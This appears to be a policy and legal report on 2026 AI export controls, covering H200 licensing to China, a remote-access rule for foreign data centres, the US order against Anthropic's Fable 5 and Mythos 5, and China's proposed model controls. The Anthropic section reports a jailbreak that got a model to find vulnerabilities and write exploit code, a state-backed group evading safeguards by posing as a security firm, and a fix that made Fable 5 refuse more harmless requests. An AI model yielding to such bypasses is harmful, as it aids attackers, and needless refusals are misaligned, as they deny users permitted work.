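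The ratio protects a two-to-one American lead in each eligible chip. It doesn't measure the overall lead, since Americans also own Blackwell and newer chips that China can't buy under this policy. It also doesn't account for how much Chinese factories can make, which was the standard Moolenaar used. CNAS put China's own 2026 output at about 390,000 H200-equivalents, with wide uncertainty, so the cap allowed exports of more than twice that amount.

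### What BIS approved

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee on request. The Office of Representative Meeks explained this when Democrats requested the H200 records. On 19 November 2026 the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used his powers under the Act to publish them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history.

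By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries got approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon has linked all four companies to the Chinese military.

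Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* breaks down some of the approvals by seller. The number 75,000 appears repeatedly.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| ByteDance, including a subsidiary | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Tencent, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Didi, including a subsidiary | 24,780 | 75,000 |

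According to PC Gamer, Bloomberg had reported that the administration was considering a limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese company, including AMD's chips. The approvals for Tencent and ByteDance are twice that. They would fit a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer from each seller, but the January rule contains no such limit.

AMD's approvals are harder to reconcile with the 50% cap than Nvidia's. CNAS estimates that Americans had bought only about 62,000 MI325Xs by the end of 2025, which would cap exports to China at about 31,000. The three AMD approvals in the table total about 225,000. Either CNAS greatly underestimated AMD's American sales, or BIS approved more than AMD could lawfully ship until those sales grew, or BIS applied the cap more loosely than it wrote it. It is unclear from the published figures which explanation is right. Nvidia's approvals, at most about 655,000 chips, are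 well under its estimated cap of 850,000.

If every approved chip had been an H200, the approvals would total 879,868 × 15,832, or about 13.9 billion TPP. That is nearly 18 times the 790 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a country like Poland for 2025 through 2027. Counting 225,000 of the chips as MI325Xs, at about 20,900 TPP each, raises the total to 15.1 billion TPP, or 19 times that allocation. The 3.4 million chips that the companies requested would have come to at least 68 times the allocation.

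### What reached China

Far fewer chips were delivered than approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that in May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. Nvidia did not give a figure for the H200 alone, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. IAPS's estimate of what the 25% charge could raise implies a price of about $30,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May.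 In November Nvidia stopped shipping these products to China, although it still had approvals.

Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The 10,000 figure is consistent with Nvidia's sales, but the 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with them. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the China sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Unless Nvidia had yet to record most of them as sales, one of the numbers is probably wrong.

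Chinese companies wanted the chips. McGuire cites reports that they had ordered about 2 million H200s by January. The Chinese government was less keen, though it published no formal ban. According to CNAS, customs authorities had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials had told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary", while discussing exemptions for research and universities.

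CNAS compares this with China's fertiliser controls in 2021, when customs inspections let officials tighten and loosen exports week by week without a published rule. Keeping H200 buyers uncertain protected demand for Huawei's chips and gave Beijing something to bargain with before a planned summit in April. It also left Beijing free to let in more American chips while Chinese factories were short, and then cut off those imports.

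American licensing also slowed deliveries. Nvidia said in a statement, according to ABC News, that review and licensing took more than half a year, and that the approvals carried strict conditions and limited volumes. But several buyers held approvals in May and still had no chips. For much of 2026 Beijing's informal limit probably kept out more H200s than Washington's written one, so the low deliveries are poor evidence that the American cap works. If Beijing had let the chips in, the January rule would have allowed Chinese companies to receive more than ten times as many as Nvidia seems to have sold them that quarter.

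### Whether the 25% charge is an export tax

The US Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." A government share of export revenue closely resembles such a tax, and lawyers raised this problem with the 15% arrangement in August 2025. For the H200, the administration collects the money when the chips enter the United States.

The H200 is made in Taiwan, but the January rule gives case-by-case review only to chips exported from the United States after testing there. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first, instead of shipping them directly to China, and pay a 25% import tariff, about $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. Trump imposed the tariff the day after BIS announced the rule. His proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, startups, public bodies and most other domestic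 uses, so the tariff applies mainly to chips headed abroad.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unsettled whether the charge is constitutional. In the government's favour, the charge falls on imports, might apply to some chips for domestic use, and would not apply to chips made in America and sold to China. The Supreme Court has also allowed general taxes that happen to fall on exporters, such as an income tax on a company that mostly exported.

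However, the Court has held that the clause forbids any tax that directly burdens exporting, even one that isn't on the goods themselves. It has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for export cargoes. A charge on goods is forbidden if it falls on them in the course of exportation, or because someone intends to export them. H200s for China would probably never enter the United States if BIS did not require it, so a court that looked past the paperwork could well find that they are already being exported when they land.

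The government could defend the charge as a fee for a service, such as the security review. The Supreme Court permits user fees on exports only if they roughly match the services the exporter uses. A percentage of the chip's value does not meet that test, and the administration does not appear to have made this argument.

Two statutes also create legal problems. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application. Opponents can argue that the tariff is such a fee because it appeared alongside the licensing rule and applies to the same chips. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban. This may be the challengers' easiest argument, since a judge could accept it without ruling on the constitutional question.

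The tariff was imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, and noted that Section 232 does authorise duties. But Section 232 is meant for dealing with harmful imports, and in this case the government requires the imports that it taxes.

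IAPS estimated that the charge could raise at most about $6.75 billion, only a little over 0.1% of a year's federal taxes. On Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales, it would raise about $600 million if it applied to all of them at their sale price.

A court may never rule on any of this, because it is unclear who could sue. Nvidia and AMD pay the charge, but if they sued and won, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that the Act forbids such payments, but they asked only to see company records. Congress could settle the statutory questions by amending either law, but it can't authorise a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

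## Licensing computing power rented from data centres abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent computing power from a chip in Malaysia without a US licence, and the chip never had to enter China. BIS restricted this kind of rental, known as remote access, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

### How renting escaped the controls

BIS's old position was that renting out computing power was not an export. It established this in a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, letting a foreigner run a program on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

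In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for chips going to any country if they were "for an entity" based in China or another restricted country. National Law Review notes that BIS did not make clear whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it from a Malaysian owner. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that US officials suspect of diverting chips, was one of the companies renting computing power to Chinese customers from the region, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

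BIS now says the 2023 requirement already covered some of this business. In its view, a supplier needed a licence if a restricted company bought the chips or was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. BIS is encouraging companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the claim as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

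The critics have a point. As recently as 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on the same requirement and told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The assurance applied only to operators acting consistently with the export rules, but an operator with Chinese tenants could reasonably have thought, based on the 2009 opinion, that it was covered.

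Even on BIS's reading, the old requirement missed the largest rentals, because it applied only when the Chinese company was the data centre's main user. A supplier needed a licence to rent a Chinese company 600 chips in a data centre that had 1,000, but not to rent it 40,000 in a data centre that had 100,000.

### Twelve million TPP

The new rule adds an absolute threshold to the older test of more than 50%, which still applies. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

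The rule covers the chips in both paragraphs of entry 3A090, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The rule still covers American chips built into a foreign-made server, although US export law often exempts foreign products with only a little American content. It does not seem to cover chips below the thresholds in 3A090, such as the H20.

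A data centre can rent up to 757 H100s or 333 B200s to restricted companies without reaching the rule's threshold. Nvidia commonly sells both chips in servers of eight, so an operator reaches the threshold with its 95th H100 server or its 42nd B200 server.

The new threshold covers only what restricted companies use, so a German operator with no such customers can install as many chips as it can buy. The AI Diffusion Rule's small-order limit covered everything a buyer imported, whoever its customers were. WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let buyers order more than twice as much without a licence, but the two limits are not directly comparable.

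The new rule is harder to reconcile with the licences BIS granted for sales inside China. Alibaba got approval to buy 75,000 H200s, about 99 times the computing power that triggers the rule. It would own those chips, so no operator could cut off its access, as one could for a customer renting 800 H100s in Tokyo. The argument for restricting rentals anyway is that they can include better chips. Current policy keeps Blackwell chips such as the B200 out of China, but before November nothing clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting tens of thousands of them elsewhere.

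TPP also measures speed, not the amount of computing done. On a plain reading of the threshold, a customer renting 700 H100s for a year falls below it, while a customer renting 800 for a week exceeds it, although the first gets about 46 times as much computing done.

### Adding up usage across linked sites

BIS adds together the computing power in "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. Linked data centers are sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole".

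A hypothetical Japanese cloud company runs its sites in Osaka, Johor and Melbourne as one network and has an unconnected site in Frankfurt. Its largest Chinese customer is a battery maker in Shenzhen.

| Customer | Site | Chips rented | TPP (millions) | Running total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery maker | Osaka | 400 H100s | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Battery maker | Johor | 150 B200s | 5.40 | 11.73 |
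| Its Singapore subsidiary | Melbourne | 50 H100s | 0.79 | 12.52 |
| Korean developer training a model for the battery maker | Osaka | 100 H100s | 1.58 | 14.11 |
| Japanese university | Osaka | 2,000 H100s | 31.66 | not counted |
| Battery maker | Frankfurt | 500 H100s | 7.92 | not counted |

The network crosses the 12 million TPP threshold when the subsidiary signs up for 50 chips in Melbourne, although no single site comes near that total. Suppliers then need a licence to send the network additional advanced chips. The Frankfurt site is counted separately and, at 7.92 million TPP, stays below the threshold.

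Lawyers seem to differ on whether to add together the computing power rented by unrelated Chinese customers. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting together the access that all restricted companies receive. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. If three unrelated Chinese companies rent 300 H100s each, the total is 14.2 million TPP under the first approach, while no group exceeds 4.8 million under the second. A cautious operator will use the higher total until BIS clarifies the rule.

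A Chinese company could also get around the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators with sites like the one in Frankfurt. It would have 7,000 in all, with no operator over the limit. If it joined them up for one big training run, BIS might well treat the sites as linked, and training over long distances is slow and difficult anyway. But to answer users' questions, each site can run its own copy of a finished model. The threshold is therefore likely to hinder Chinese companies more in training large models than in running them.

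### Customers' customers and missing information

The rule covers the Korean developer in the table because coverage depends on more than who signs the contract. According to Katten, the rule applies to a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Otherwise, a Chinese company could hire a foreign contractor to rent the chips and send it the finished model.

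The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and under US export law knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS expects suppliers to collect and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

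Under the presumption, a supplier that ships to a secretive operator takes on the legal risk itself, so it has a reason to ask questions it might otherwise avoid. An operator that wants chips next year has a reason to cooperate. This arrangement looks stronger than the screening that BIS requires of Chinese buyers of the H200, because an operator in Johor or Osaka does not usually answer to the Chinese government. But the operator may not know who is using its chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to learn who their customers' customers are. When the customer is a broker or reseller, the operator may see only one large account with many users behind it.

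The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre begins with local customers and later takes on enough Chinese ones to exceed the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if they had no part in the original import. Suppliers that ship without a licence must now warn recipients of this duty in writing. The rule also lets BIS extend the requirement to a particular company by letter.

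### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

The rule took effect before the public had commented on it, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with more computing power than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting on that date. This probably won't be rare, given how long Nvidia says its China licences took. BIS also has not published the factors it will weigh, so operators can't easily tell whether applying is worthwhile.

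BIS warns that operators who miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". A small operator with no plans to expand might accept that risk, but a growing one would struggle without new American chips.

### The exception for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use AI to decide which products or videos to show each user. BIS considers these "commercial recommender systems" less of a threat to national security and exempts computing power that serves only them. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier made. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs such systems on an enormous scale and could benefit greatly from the exemption.

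The definition covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and excludes anything that generates new text, images, audio, video or software. A company that ranks videos and trains a chatbot on the same rented chips would not qualify.

It is also unclear how long the exception lasts. Its text sets no time limit, but Katten points out that in the rule's preamble, BIS gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence. Courts normally give more weight to a regulation than to its preamble, so the exception should still apply after 90 days, but Katten advises companies to confirm that it is available before relying on it.

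Enforcing the exception will be hard even if BIS clarifies the wording, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. An operator that rents out bare machines can't normally see what its customer is running, so it would mostly be reporting what the customer told it.

### Five countries with a separate licence duty

BIS also now requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. That brings the number of countries subject to such a requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500. Katten reports that BIS will decide applications case by case, considering the country's own export controls and how well it cooperates. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

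Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in these five countries, as long as their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The table shows whether a supplier needs a licence to ship B200s to a data centre that does not rent significant computing power to restricted companies.

| Owner of the data centre | In Malaysia | In Japan |
|---|---|---|
| American company | No, but the supplier reports monthly | No |
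| Malaysian or Japanese company | Yes | No |
| Chinese company's subsidiary | Yes | Yes |

An American cloud company in Johor can therefore take delivery of chips while a Malaysian competitor there waits for permission. The Diffusion Rule also favoured American operators, but here the advantage covers only deliveries. The remote access rule applies to the American company, as to any other, if it wants to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers from Johor. Its data centres in Virginia appear to be outside the rule, because a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported.

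BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls, and that it may put foreign companies that take part on the Entity List.

Malaysia's trade ministry had already begun, in July 2025, to require a permit for exporting or transhipping high-performance American AI chips. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and their imports of graphics processors (the type of chip Nvidia makes), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

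The electricity figure is a useful check on the import figure. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts when busy, before cooling. If a data centre reports importing 10,000 but uses only 2 megawatts, inspectors should ask where the rest of the chips went. Malaysia's disclosures could therefore help to catch smuggling. They would reveal little about remote access unless operators also had to name their customers, because a chip uses the same power whether it is rented to a company in Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur.

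The rule also makes it harder to obtain advanced chips by designing them and having a foreign factory make them. When the designer is based in one of the five countries or certain others, foundries now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced logic chip is restricted. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel that BIS has not already approved.

### Can BIS license a service?

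BIS's past positions add to the doubt about whether the 2018 Act lets it regulate a service. In a 2009 opinion, BIS put renting computing power outside the rules. It later backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly grant it this authority but has not become law.

BIS answers that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls". Suppliers already needed a licence to ship chips for a Chinese company, and BIS says the new rule stops the same company from getting access to the same chips by another route. BIS also ties the licence to the hardware. Its regulations count a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, and BIS treats a data centre's switch from permitted to restricted customers as such a change.

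The argument is strongest for new shipments. BIS has long required licences based on how a buyer plans to use an item, and a supplier that ships B200s to an operator serving Chinese customers is plainly exporting something. The argument is much weaker for chips installed years ago. When a Malaysian operator signs a new Chinese tenant, the chips stay in place and keep the same owner. The operator was already renting out computing power, so a court might not accept that the use of the chips has changed. The 90-day requirement has a further problem because, as WilmerHale notes, BIS did not identify which prohibition a licence would lift for services that began before the rule.

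These doubts may matter less in practice than in law. BIS undoubtedly has the power to deny an operator future chips, and few large operators could risk losing their supply to win a legal argument. The 2018 Act also exempts export controls from the ordinary procedure for challenging agency rules in court. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, or wait to be penalised and raise the point in its defence.

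The split between agencies could do more to weaken the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it, but BIS receives the applications, writes the guidance and investigates violations. Case-by-case review gives BIS enough discretion to grant nearly every application or hardly any without changing the rule. It has already approved large sales to buyers in China itself, so operators with Chinese customers have some reason to expect lenient treatment. But the officials who wrote the rule may press BIS to be strict, and Congress can demand the licensing records, as it did for the H200.

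## Government limits on access to AI models

A finished model is harder to police than a chip because a developer can send a copy abroad without shipping anything through customs. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about 2 terabytes. That fits on a portable disk and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour.

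Anyone who receives the 2-terabyte file of weights would still need at least 15 H200 chips just to hold it in memory, so limits on chips also restrain people who get hold of weights.

A developer can give customers abroad access to a model by handing over its weights, answering their queries from servers at home, or installing the model on a server abroad while keeping control of it. In the last two cases, customers send queries through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Weights are the hardest form of access to take back because customers can copy them. Customers who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards.

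A law on model exports has to specify which of these counts as an export. The US and Chinese governments have given three different answers since January 2025.

### The American control on model weights

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A developer would need about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed to do 10^26 operations in 100 days. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces the 10^26 threshold to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and notes that a Californian AI law, SB 53, also uses it.

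Sending these weights to a company outside the United States and its 18 chosen allies would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused. American developers could still have stored weights in other countries if they met security standards. BIS left out published weights, since anyone can download them. The White House said the control would also not cover a closed model weaker than the best published one. So if a Chinese company had published a very strong model, American companies could have exported the weights of every weaker closed model without a licence.

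The BIS rule restricted exporting a model's weights, but not using the model to answer queries. This would have burdened American developers little, because the weights of a leading closed model are among their most valuable secrets and developers rarely give them to customers. The rule's main use would probably have been to set a security standard for weights stored abroad and to stop companies from selling weights to foreign governments or investors.

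The threshold also measured the computing used to train a model rather than the model's ability. Developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computing, so a model trained in 2027 with 8 × 10^25 operations could easily outperform a 2025 model that was above the threshold.

BIS never enforced the entry, but it was still on the list when the Commerce Department took a different approach to two models in June 2026.

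### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations that look for and fix software flaws. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) calls the order the first export control to target specific AI models.

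The legal basis is only partly clear. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued an export control directive. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, describes it as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act that required an individual licence. The blog is a weak source for a legal point, but its account is consistent with The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, which reports that the department later dropped a "licence requirement". If the blog's description is right, the department used the same tool against Anthropic that it had used against Nvidia's H20.

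A letter about chips covers goods that cross a border, but most users affected by this order received only the model's answers. BIS had long held that letting a foreigner run a program on an American server was not an export. US rules do treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. This could explain why the order covered foreign engineers who work on the model, but it is a poor explanation for cutting off a customer in Lyon who types questions into a website. The government could argue that some answers contain controlled technology, such as working attack code, but it would then have to explain why it barred all the others. No court considered the question, because the order lasted only 18 days.

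Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can block a country fairly well by internet address and billing details, and some do so under their own policies. But those details don't show citizenship, so a developer can't use them to tell a Canadian in Chicago from an American there.

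The security concern was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found that they could get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly gave its findings to the administration, and the White House worried that China could use the same method, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. RANE describes the method as a route into Mythos 5, while Anthropic describes it as a bypass of Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which may explain the difference.

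### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's one technical change was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique that Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 also now refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and an older model answers them instead.

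The company also made commitments about future models:

- Government evaluators will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
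- It will work with other companies on a shared, voluntary security standard, including a way of scoring how serious a bypass is.

Anthropic presents these measures as an extension of its existing work with the government. They take the form of a voluntary policy, but the company published them on the day the government lifted a ban. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No federal law requires developers to get a model approved before releasing it, but the export control letter had much the same effect as such a law for three weeks.

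### Whether the order was justified

The government's case starts with what the models can do. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and the company had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards. Within three days of the release, a major technology company had told the government about a way to bypass them. Officials could not know that evening how much more the method might unlock. Cutting off online access is also reversible, so a mistaken pause would interrupt service for a few weeks, whereas waiting too long could let an attacker into important systems.

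Foreign governments misuse these models through ordinary accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 companies and public bodies. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences.

Anthropic replied that the method gave users no special capabilities. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5. The company argued that recalling models over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the standard to everyone. It also objected that the letter gave no details and that the government had given it only verbal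 evidence. But Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, adds that the order left GPT-5.5 on sale. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, that model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An earlier preview of Mythos had succeeded more often on the same test. In Cody's view, the order gave OpenAI an advantage and took a good defensive tool away from American security teams. He also discusses the order alongside the Pentagon's decision in February to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, though this does not show that the dispute caused the order.

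Cody argues more broadly that governments can't contain software. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, investigated a programmer who had spread it, and relaxed its controls once officials saw that they couldn't contain published mathematics. He contrasts this with limits on chipmaking equipment, which have worked because the machines are heavy and few companies make them. The comparison with encryption fits published weights but not Fable 5, which Anthropic kept on servers it controlled and switched off worldwide.

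The central question in the dispute is whether the method gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. The published evidence favours Anthropic. Kimi K2.7 is the most awkward example for the government, because an American export control can't keep from China a capability that a Chinese model already has. But most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product. The company says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

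Nationality is harder to defend as the dividing line. The hackers of 2025 had lied about who they were, and similar groups could claim to be American. A nationality check would mostly have stopped legitimate foreign customers, who would not lie. If officials thought the bypass was dangerous, an order to fix it for all users would have matched the problem better, but the 2018 Act gives the department power over exports, not product safety. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce". The department could send another letter to Anthropic or any other developer at any time.

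### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed, in Announcement No. 48, to add 40 technologies to the country's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 are in AI. China would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

The bans cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical systems, and models trained on "core data", China's most closely guarded class of data. Other entries cover AI agents, chip design, finding software vulnerabilities, and ways of linking more than 10,000 AI chips, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Another entry covers translation between Chinese and ethnic minority languages.

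The licence requirement for leading models covers their weights and the "core technology" behind them, including source code, architecture and training methods. It applies to any model that meets at least one of three tests. ChinaTalk checked which Chinese models did so in October.

| Test | Chinese models that met it | Problem with the test |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None; the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 | It misses strong models from companies short of chips |
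| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 | A developer can stop just below the line |
| A place in the world's top ten when exported | Unclear | The draft does not name a ranking |

The parameter test suits Chinese developers better than the American measure does, because many of them build "mixture of experts" models. These have very many parameters but use only a small part of them for each task, so they need less computing to train than their size suggests. The operations test could start to matter soon if Beijing lets American chips in. At 40% of peak speed, the 75,000 H200s that BIS approved for Alibaba could do 10^26 operations in about 39 days.

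The top-ten test is by far the broadest. It counts overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and worldwide usage, as measured by public evaluations from "mainstream" testers. Rankings often disagree, and a mediocre but very popular model could qualify on usage alone. Because the test applies at the time of export, a model can also move in and out of the controls as competitors release new models.

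A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a wider class than core data. A developer may need a licence even if the data never leaves China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, notes an exemption where such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets other safety conditions. Important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources is also exempt.

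The Chinese commerce ministry gives security as its main reason for the proposed export controls. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's warning that criminals or hostile groups could use AI tools against infrastructure, defence and government systems. ChinaTalk reads the controls on leading models, chip design and computing clusters mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property. That reading fits the draft better, because the tests for leading models measure size and ability, not potential harm.

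### Serving a model and exporting it

The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology leaves China, so a foreign customer who uses a restricted Chinese model through an API, a website, an app or a software subscription does not receive an export. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes the draft controls as separating model weights from the products and services that companies build on them.

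Delivering the weights to a foreign customer is an export, even if the Chinese company keeps all the intellectual property and the customer holds only a licence to use them. Installing the model on a server abroad is also an export, even if the developer runs the server. The ministry proposes an automatic licence for servers the developer runs, because the developer keeps control. The ministry excludes lightweight versions that run on a customer's own phone or computer, but it has not defined how much smaller a version must be. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on a product's label.

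The exemption for online services, as the ministry describes it, refers to restricted models, so it may not help a developer whose model is in a banned class. The ban on models trained on core data specifically mentions models that developers provide as services.

China's controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Publishing a restricted model for the first time counts as an export and needs a licence, which the government would grant automatically, almost as soon as the developer files. The earlier US rule from BIS did not cover published weights at all. China's approach allows the open releases that have made Chinese models popular abroad to continue, but the government learns of each one and could later stop approving them automatically.

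### What Chinese developers must do now

The comment period on the draft catalogue changes ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted a final text by early December. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still refers to a proposal, although the firm may have written it earlier.

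A duty to register exports has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which Beijing had done this. An exporter must file before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership to someone abroad
- licenses technology in China for use abroad
- lets a foreign party become the owner or controller of the technology
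- does anything else that the ministry specifies later

Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October also count. Through registration, the government learns who is sending what to whom before it settles the final rules. Registration is not a licence and does not ban the listed technologies. Exporters decide for themselves whether they have to file, and Akin says it is still unsettled which activities the duty covers.

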